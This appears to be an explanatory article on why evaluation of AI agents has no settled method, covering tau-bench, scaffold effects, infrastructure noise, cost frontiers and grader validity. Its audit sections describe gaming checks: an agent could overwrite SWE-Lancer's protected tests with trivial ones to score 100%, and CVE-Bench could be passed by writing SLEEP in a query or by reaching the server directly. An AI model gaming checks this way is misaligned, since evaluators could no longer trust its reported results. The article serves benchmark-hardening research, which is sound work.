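# Evaluating AI agents and multi-agent systems: why there is no settled method

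## What happens when an AI agent is evaluated

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools to work towards a goal in steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent can search a database, edit a file or book a flight, then use the result to choose its next step. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. Developers do this to find out whether a change made their product better or worse, buyers do it to choose between products, and regulators increasingly expect it. Agent evaluations have multiplied since 2023, but researchers still do not agree on how to run them or what the scores measure.

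### One run from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used test of customer-service agents. The name is short for "tool-agent-user". The test comes from Sierra, a company that builds such agents, and has a retail half and an airline half. In one airline problem, a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to change the flight. The airline's rules forbid changing basic economy flights, so the agent has to refuse and offer instead to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

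That problem is a *task*, which consists of a starting situation, a goal and a standard of success. The agent acts on an *environment*, which here consists of the customer and databases holding 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. The *model* is the part of the agent that generates text. The rest of the agent is the *scaffold*, which consists of the prompt containing the airline's policy, thirteen tools for looking up and changing records, and the loop that passes each tool call to the database and the reply back to the model. The scaffold matters a good deal. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The *test harness* is the software that sets up the task, starts the conversation,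 stops the agent if it has not finished after thirty actions, and records the score.

A *run* is one attempt at one task. In one possible run of this task, the customer asks to move to another flight. The agent asks for a user ID and a reservation number, looks up the reservation, and finds that the cabin is basic economy. The tool for changing flights does not check the fare rules, so the agent could easily make the change by mistake. An agent that follows the policy refuses, and then has to work out whether it may cancel instead. Any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, a basic economy passenger needs travel insurance and a covered reason, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Suppose the customer booked this morning. The agent offers to cancel and rebook, searches for flights, lists the details, waits for an explicit yes, cancels the old reservation and creates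 the new one. The simulated customer has nothing more to ask and ends the conversation.

The full record of all this, with every message, tool call and result in order, is the *trajectory*. The *grader* is whatever decides if the run succeeded. In τ-bench, it is a short program that compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer particular facts, such as a price. A run scores 1 if it passes every check that applies and 0 otherwise, no matter how pleasant or convincing the conversation was. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, likewise defines the outcome of a flight booking as whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it has booked the flight.

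The terms for these things vary between papers. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript", and uses "harness" for both the scaffold ("agent harness") and the testing software ("evaluation harness"). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) remarks that the literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. So when a paper reports a result "with a different harness", either the scaffold or the testing software may have changed.

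### What changes when the test has many steps

Most earlier tests of language models compared a model's reply to a question with a stored answer. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe how agents changed what testers have to ask, from whether an output was correct to whether a system behaved correctly over time.

Agents are difficult to evaluate partly because their actions change the environment, so an early error can spoil everything after it, whereas a wrong answer in a written quiz leaves the next question as it was. Yao and colleagues give an example from a retail run, in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The store's rules allow only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect both items before it acts. The agent, running on GPT-4o, exchanged the keyboard as soon as the customer had picked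 a replacement, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the agent then tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool returned an error, because only delivered orders qualify. The agent passed the customer to a human colleague with a note saying that the order had in fact arrived.

There are also usually several good ways to reach the same result. An agent may look up the customer before or after the flights, and may phrase its questions in different ways. τ-bench allows for this by comparing only the final databases, but writing the tasks then takes a lot of work, because each instruction must allow exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and an agent that did nothing wrong would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore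 wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, tightened the wording and tried again. They ran each retail task more than forty times and rechecked the ones that agents rarely or never solved.

Even then, an agent can find a solution that nobody planned for. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy while working on a flight-booking problem in a later version of the test. The loophole gave the customer a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

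Runs are slow and expensive, too. In 2024 each retail conversation cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. Almost 96% of the agent's cost was for input, mostly the long policy and the tool descriptions. Testers have to multiply the 61-cent total by the number of tasks, models, scaffolds and repetitions, and they seem to cut back on repetitions. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from a public leaderboard covering nine benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to score them), and found that the same model in the same scaffold had rarely tried the same task twice. Language models generate text partly at random, so a single attempt is weak evidence of what an agent would do on the next one.

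### One agent, a team, or agents with different users

τ-bench tests one agent. The customer is a language model as well, but it belongs to the environment and nobody scores it. The line blurs a little in the telecom tasks that Barres and Dong (2025) added in *τ²-Bench*. There the customer has tools too, as someone with a faulty phone would, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. Agents did markedly worse under this arrangement than when they worked with no user at all, and Barres and Dong could separate errors of reasoning from errors of communication. Getting another party to do the right thing is evidently an ability that a solo test can miss.

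Several agents can also work as a team for one user. One might read the policy, another search for flights, and another check the booking before it goes through. The airline grader would need no changes, because there is still one customer and one correct final database. It is harder to tell whether the team does better than a single agent would with the same resources, and which agent is at fault when the team fails.

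Grading changes again when agents serve different users. In τ-bench's flight data, one flight from New York to Atlanta has a single economy seat left. If two customers want it and each has their own agent, the grader has no single expected database to compare with. One agent will get the seat, and the other's failure is weak evidence about its competence, since it might have succeeded against a slower rival.

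Both the team and the rivals are *multi-agent systems*: two or more agents whose actions affect one another. An *interaction effect* is any difference between what such a group does and what tests of each agent alone would predict. Most of the literature concerns single agents. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) covers well over a hundred benchmarks and datasets, and states at the outset that interactions between agents are not its main focus.

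### Agent benchmarks since 2023

Tests of programs that operate websites are older than today's agents. MiniWoB (2017) had programs click buttons and fill in toy forms on synthetic pages, and WebShop (2022) simulated an online shop. Several benchmarks for language models as agents appeared in 2023. *AgentBench* (2023), which described itself as the first systematic one, tested 27 models in eight environments. WebArena used working copies of websites from four common domains, and its best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 10.59% of the tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from that October, reported this figure and described agent evaluation as "in its infancy".

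SWE-bench, also from 2023, tested whether models could fix real problems that users had reported in software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them, but it was hardly acting as an agent. As Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, the model received the relevant code in its prompt and wrote out a fix as text. Other researchers later gave models a terminal to search and edit files. The early and later SWE-bench scores therefore reflect differences in what the models were allowed to do as well as how good they were.

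These numbers are now out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the coding test, Anthropic records a rise from 40% to more than 80% within one year. GPT-4o led the τ-bench airline tasks in 2024 with 35.2%. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the top score for the airline tasks in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results, with 80.0%. (OpenRouter is a company that passes users' requests on to models hosted by many providers.) Performance has improved, but the two airline figures come from different versions of the test and different set-ups, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the improvement.

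As scores rise, designers replace the tests with harder ones. El Filali and Bedar cite a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. The τ-bench family shows how quickly this happens. In March 2026 Sierra released *𝜏³-Bench*, which added live voice calls and banking tasks in which agents must find the rules in 698 internal documents. The best model succeeded on about a quarter of the banking tasks. The release also corrected faults in the older tasks, though *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, still counts some of the family's tasks as invalid.

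Six months later, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had the agent under test build a customer-service agent instead of acting as one, starting from a business's records, a client with requirements and an inherited codebase. Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's coding scaffold Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, while a reference version written by experts passed 82.2%. The maintainers have also marked the original τ-bench code as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. These changes keep the tests informative, but they also mean that there is no continuous series of measurements from 2023 to the present.

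### What a settled method would consist of

A method for evaluating agents would be settled if two competent groups, testing the same agent independently, got about the same score and interpreted it the same way. This would require four things, none of which is fully in place: agreement on what the score describes (the *evaluation target*), on how to obtain it, and on how to interpret it, and a known margin of error.

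The lack of an agreed target is easy to overlook because a score for a model looks the same as a score for a complete agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. If both ran inside the same scaffold, the gap is evidence about the models, at least within that scaffold. If each ran inside a scaffold tuned for it, the gap is between two complete agents, and the lower-scoring agent may contain the better model. People report both kinds of result as "agent performance".

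Evaluators partly agree on procedure. Everyone who runs a given version of τ-bench gets the same tasks, policy and grader, but there is much less agreement beyond a single benchmark. Ordinary software has international testing standards (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119), but *Looking Forward* (2025) finds that they fall short for agents, which do not behave the same way twice and can act in ways the tester did not list in advance. The abstract of *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* states that no earlier work had examined the methodological problems of such tests. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing a "systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but El Filali and Bedar point out that it offers little guidance on what those protocols should contain. Efforts to write common protocols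 are under way.

A leaderboard can rank complete agents reliably and still be a poor guide to which underlying model is better. Hardy and colleagues estimated how far the rankings on 22 benchmarks can be trusted, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (it reflects only lasting differences). For complete agents, each a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the underlying models, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having tried each model in so few scaffolds.

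Two organizations can reasonably interpret the same score on the airline tasks differently. Sierra presents its benchmark as a test of whether a model can reliably see a customer's problem through to the end. OpenRouter runs the airline tasks continuously to spot differences between the companies that host a model, and says it is not trying to measure the model's capability. It chose these tasks because they have what it calls a "high floor", which makes them useful for this purpose. A drop from 80% to 70% would suggest a less reliable agent under Sierra's interpretation, but would give OpenRouter a reason to check the host.

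## Whether a score describes the model or the whole agent

Sierra and OpenRouter interpret the same airline score differently because they want to know different things, and people who compare models have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues, who gave the example of two models scoring 62 and 58, argue that "LLM agent performance" (LLM: large language model) refers to several quantities. Which one a score measures depends on two choices testers make, often without reporting them.

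### Two choices and four designs

The *candidate boundary* separates what is being compared from everything around it. The prompt, memory and tools are outside the boundary if the candidate is a model, and inside it if the candidate is a complete agent, in which case each developer may change them freely. The *condition policy* covers everything outside the boundary, which the tester can either keep the same for every candidate or vary over a list of conditions drawn up in advance. Any other difference between the candidates' runs is a confound, an uncontrolled cause that might explain the gap in their scores.

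The two boundaries and two policies combine to give four designs, and a result of 62 to 58 means something different in each. If models A and B share a scaffold, tasks, budget and grader, A's lead holds only for that setup. A might not make the better product if each developer could build whatever it liked around its model.

If each developer supplies its own scaffold, a buyer can compare the two agents directly, but B may still be the better model. In a shared scaffold, A might score 55 and B 58, because A loses the better memory system that normally makes up for its weaker model. Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing. Engineers can compare engines on a test bench, but a lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so a faster lap does not prove that the engine is better.

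The other two designs test robustness. For models, the tester repeats the shared-scaffold comparison in several scaffolds. Suppose A scores 62, 57 and 60 in three of them, and B scores 58, 61 and 59. A wins twice, but the averages are only a third of a point apart, so A's original four-point lead was mostly specific to one scaffold. For complete agents, the tester keeps the agents the same and changes something external, such as halving the spending limit. Rewriting the prompt would test a model's robustness, but a complete agent includes its prompt, so rewriting it would change the agent being tested.

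Zhu and colleagues want leaderboards to keep models and complete agents in separate tracks, with no combined ranking. When a benchmark changes between versions, as τ-bench has, they propose that its maintainers run the same few candidates on both versions and link the two sets of results only if all the scores shift by about the same amount and the candidates stay in the same order. Their argument is conceptual, and these distinctions would matter little if scaffolds and test conditions hardly affected scores.

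### What moves a score besides the model

Some of the text in a prompt is part of the task, like the airline's policy in τ-bench, and every system being tested should receive it. Worked examples, planning routines and advice on recovering from errors usually come from the scaffold, and two models that get different advice are not taking quite the same test.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long tasks the scaffold controls what stays in memory. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold never shortens the history, and with the model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts at hard tasks ended because the history had outgrown the window. Claude Code and OpenCode, which condense the history, each lost at most one attempt this way. Most of the 11 were on tasks that the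 other scaffolds also failed, so the effect on the score was smaller than that count suggests. Condensing can also go wrong. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot scaffold and found that in 38 of them the scaffold had replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model saw it.

Tool formats can matter more. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in a scaffold named Goose. The model made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, nearly always one for reading files. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line, and other models did. The mistaken calls affected 33 tasks, so they explain only part of the gap. In some other runs, the model made the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

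Scaffolds also differ in how they handle failures. When a response hits the provider's length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In Liu and Han's larger set of 445 coding tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts with Qwen3.8-27B ended on a truncated response, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with this model. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but too few to rule out chance.

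Limits on steps or spending do not affect all agents equally. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot scaffold made more than 40 requests to the model on 85 of the 274 general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, and no other scaffold did so on any of them. A cap of 40 requests would have cut off only Nanobot runs, including 51 that went on to score at least 0.8 out of 1.

Live websites add variation that nobody controls. BrowseComp, a test of web research, has no fixed collection of pages, so the search results depend on the day. A later version, BrowseComp-Plus, supplies one. Internet access can also let an agent look up the solution. When Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version history, Claude Opus 4.8's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

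### Infrastructure noise

The machine that runs the test is also part of the set-up. In a coding test, the agent installs packages and runs programs inside a container, a sealed-off share of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an allowance for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded it even briefly, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed it for short periods.

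Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. As the allowance rose to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the extra resources let agents use methods that a smaller allowance ruled out.

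One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-analysis packages, which makes a small container run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model looks better, and neither a low limit nor a high one is obviously right.

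The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also suspects that scores vary with the time of day, because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it has not measured this. It advises giving each task a guaranteed allowance and a higher ceiling, close enough together that scores at the two do not detectably differ. It says readers should be sceptical of leads below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched. A lead of 62 to 58 is above that threshold, but the difference in scores across the full range of settings on Terminal-Bench was large enough to reverse it.

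### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Testers can remove some of this variation by running everything on one system. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did this for 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier testers had run the same scaffold on four or more of these models for only 2 of the 9 benchmarks. The project's test harness accepts any scaffold that offers a simple standard function, spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines and logs the cost of every model call. The runs differ in model, scaffold and benchmark, although the budget ruled out some combinations. The team estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark, Online Mind2Web, would have cost about $20,000.

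On that benchmark, the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and the Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, though their accuracies were two percentage points apart. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so this result can't show which of those differences raised the cost. Other comparisons in the project do separate the effects of model and scaffold. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

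All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leaderboard's most striking case came after the paper. The project's pages on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and on the scaffold *Claude Code* give these results for CORE-Bench Hard:

| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.78% | $87.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.22% | $168.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General-purpose | 33.33% | $127.41 |
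| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.22% | $331.79 |

Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent scored about the same as Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, but the two models are 36 points apart when both run in Claude Code. The scaffold was mostly what limited Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent. The team had published the CORE-Agent result about a week before the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent in the Claude Code one. After checking his result and correcting a few grading errors, they announced the outcome in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. (The costs leave out discounts for repeated input, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.)

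### Comparing accuracy at a given cost

An agent can often buy accuracy by reasoning for longer or checking its work again, so a score without a price is hard to use. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost and look for the *frontier*, the best accuracy available at each level of spending. Take four imaginary agents:

| Agent | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| P | $1.00 | 30% |
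| Q | $2.50 | 36% |
| R | $4.00 | 50% |
| S | $5.00 | 45% |

Nobody should choose S, because R costs less and solves more tasks. Q is off the frontier too, even though P solves fewer tasks and R costs more, because a user could do better by sending half the tasks to P and half to R at random. That would cost $2.50 per task on average and solve 40%. The frontier starts at zero, because deploying no agent costs nothing and solves nothing, and it runs in a straight line from P to R. The case for mixing assumes that only averages matter, so a company that owes every customer the same service might still prefer Q.

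By this measure, expensive models did poorly in 2025. The most expensive one was on the frontier for only 1 of the 9 benchmarks, while the very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for 7. These results go out of date quickly because prices change. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one benchmark when usage was measured in dollars, but for three when it was measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for).

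Paying for more reasoning was also often poor value. Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher effort setting, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Newer models may use the extra effort better, but the gains can still be small. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a leaderboard for code quality. On it, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 16.33% of 196 checkpoints at its extra-high setting, at $3.87 per checkpoint, and 14.80% at medium, at $1.33. The difference is three checkpoints, and the two entries also used different versions of the scaffold.

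*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in two scaffolds each, on 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, passed 28.0% of the tasks for $178. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 20.7% for $269, a lower score at a higher price. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 passed 8.5% for $205 in Claude Code and 9.8% for $52 in a plainer scaffold, Terminus-2. Part of that price gap may come from the way Claude Code connected to the model, which can lose discounts for repeated input.

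A scaffold can make an agent cost much more without improving its work. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as another scaffold, OpenClaw, and completed fewer tasks in full (24.8% against 31.0%). Liu and Han traced such differences to the instructions a scaffold sends with every step, the history it keeps and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds compared, because the model took more steps and the history kept growing.

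### Whether one fixed scaffold makes a comparison fair

One response is to put every model in the same scaffold. This prevents developers from gaining an advantage by spending more on scaffold engineering, and it lets other researchers repeat the test. The drawback, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, is that testing the most that models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. A more serious objection is that a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others, which would make the comparison unfair.

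This distinction matters more if scaffolds strongly affect scores, and published estimates of their effect look contradictory. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. They ran three closely matched models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models did, and switching scaffolds reversed the order of a pair of models in six of nine comparisons.

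Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using results from 8 models on 54 benchmarks. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, likewise found average scaffold effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, compared with a spread of 27.2 points between models.

Both results can be right, because each ratio depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues chose models of similar strength and built scaffolds that differed sharply, from one with no error recovery to one with constant self-checking. Shi and colleagues compared models ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, in scaffolds that were all reasonably complete. The reversals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is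 one success in 200 attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that identical runs can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Liu and Han allowed for this by rerunning the same agents unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run. Swapping the model changed 26%. Averaged over four models on the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart. The choice among finished, widely used coding scaffolds therefore seems to have a small average effect on accuracy.

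But a small average can hide large effects on particular models, which would make a shared scaffold unfair. OpenCode lost 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. That lead nearly disappeared on the larger set. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of compliance with banking rules, one model ranked first when a reviewer checked the agent's work and last when the agent had to search for the policy. The margins of error overlapped, so the exact ranks mean little.

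The clearest example of a reversal comes from *Harness-Bench*, with 274 tasks and one attempt at each:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.8 | 66.2 |

With Claude Code as the shared scaffold, DeepSeek scored 4.8 points higher than Kimi. With OpenCode, Kimi scored 3.3 points higher than DeepSeek. Switching from Claude Code to OpenCode raised Kimi's score by 9.5 points and DeepSeek's by 1.4. Repeat runs might shrink these gaps, but even careful testing with a single scaffold would not have revealed that the ranking reversed.

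Training is one likely reason why models fit some scaffolds better. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Missing tools can have a similar effect. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 led GLM 5.2 by 19.5 points when they ran in vendors' scaffolds (Codex for GPT-5.5, Claude Code for GLM 5.2). The lead was 9.7 points when both ran in Terminus-2, which has no built-in tools for images or the web. Running every model in a plain scaffold gives them all the same tools, but it doesn't measure what each could do with better ones.

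Zhu and colleagues accept that no reference scaffold is neutral, and claim only that using one supports a conclusion about the models tested in it. That seems right, and it is often enough, because a reasonable change of scaffold will rarely alter the order of two models that are 20 points apart. But a single scaffold is not enough when the gap is four points. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds, with everything else held constant and the details of each scaffold published. Liu and Han would also run each combination a second time. The extra runs multiply the cost, and the experiment by Shi and colleagues, with two scaffolds per model and three attempts at each task, used more than $300,000 of computing.

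## Whether passing the test means the task was done

Even a well-matched comparison between two agents assumes that the grader counts their successes correctly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits this assumption into two conditions. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. A pass is good evidence of the ability only when both conditions hold.

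Each "if and only if" makes two claims, so each condition can fail in two directions. The τ-bench customer who wants to change a basic economy ticket can illustrate all four failures:

| | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | An agent that knows nothing about fare rules does nothing, which leaves the booking as it should be | The booking tool is out of order, so even a competent agent cannot rebook the customer |
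| Outcome validity | The agent gives the customer a false reason for refusing, but the grader checks only the database | The agent finds a permitted solution that differs from the stored one |

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 6% of its retail tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, and the correct final database is the one the agent started with. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these airline tasks, which puts it ahead of the GPT-4o agent, which passes 35% of the airline tasks. GPT-4o may still have earned its passes, but we can't tell from the score alone whether an agent read the policy and refused for the right reason or crashed at the start.

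Zhu and colleagues list this fault under both conditions, and both classifications are defensible. If the agent only has to leave the booking alone, the grader is right but the task is too easy. If the agent has to explain to the customer why the change is impossible, the grader leaves most of the task unchecked. Outcome validity therefore depends on what counts as finishing the task, and people can disagree about that even when the grading software works perfectly.

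### How automatic graders go wrong

The simplest graders compare the agent's answer with a stored string. A grader that requires an exact match will reject "six" when the stored answer is "6", while one that looks for the stored answer anywhere in the reply will accept "not 6" or a list of every number from 1 to 10. In WebArena, the website benchmark, string matching ignored surplus text around the right answer, and a model that graded tasks with no valid answer accepted empty replies. These faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The instructions for one task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script searched the list for the ordinary name "Foscarnet". An agent that followed the instructions would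 fail.

Coding benchmarks usually rely on unit tests, which run parts of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so a wrong fix can pass. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong, presumably because the leading entries were close together.

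A fuzz test generates many inputs automatically and compares the program's output with that of a reference version. It helps only if the inputs can expose a difference. For example, relu, a function common in neural networks, returns zero for every negative number, so a thousand random negative inputs cannot distinguish a correct version from a program that always returns zero. KernelBench has models write kernels, small programs for graphics chips. Its fuzz tests varied the numbers in the input arrays but not the arrays' shape or memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of kernels from earlier research, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. The error could differ for kernels from another system.

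State matching, which τ-bench uses to compare databases, has a different weakness. The stored answer has to include every acceptable final state, or the grader will fail agents that reach one it omits. It also has to cover whatever the agent should have left alone, or the grader will miss damage there. OSWorld, a test of computer use, often identified parts of live websites by labels in the pages' code, and 13 of the 46 problems in its Chrome section broke when the websites changed. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered the score of the best open-source agent of the time by 28 points. That is probably an upper limit, because 13 of 46 is 28%, so the agent would have to solve every broken problem after a repair to gain that much.

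### An audit of ten benchmarks

These cases come mostly from an audit in which Zhu and colleagues collected 17 benchmarks that leading developers used or that had won academic awards, and examined ten in detail. Seven had problems with outcome validity, seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. For eight, the reporting did not mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design.

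The most complete failure was in SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark that kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Without the password, an agent could still list the archive's contents and overwrite them. It could replace every test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1, and score 100% without solving any task. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could do this, but not that any agent on the leaderboard had done it.

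A benchmark scores 1 or 0 on each item of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The items on task validity include whether every task starts from a clean environment, whether the agent can get at the answers, and whether the developers have a program that solves all the tasks automatically. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If the grader uses unit tests, for example, developers should have people check them and should also measure how much of the code they exercise. The items on reporting include statistical significance, the estimated effect of known faults, and the scores of trivial agents.

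The best evidence that the checklist is useful comes from CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites that have real security holes. In one kind of attack, the attacker adds a command to a database query that tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. CVE-Bench checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

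Another attack tricks the website into contacting a forbidden server. Following the item about automatic solutions, Zhu and colleagues ran several rounds of mock attacks and noticed that agents always passed, because they were on the same network as the server and could contact it themselves without tricking the website. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percentage points.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

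A checklist is reliable only if each item is checked carefully. SWE-bench Verified got a point for every item on task validity, on the reasoning that its tasks were real problems with real fixes, so agents could solve them. Less than a year later, its creators abandoned it because many of the tasks were close to impossible.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts how the benchmark was created to fix problems in the original SWE-bench. Each task in the original pairs a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the tests that accompanied the eventual fix. The agent gets the report and the code, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests succeed and breaks nothing that worked before. Some of the tests rejected correct fixes, and some reports were too vague, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers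 review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an entry in a public collection of benchmark results, lists 93 reviewers, cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the remaining tasks contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

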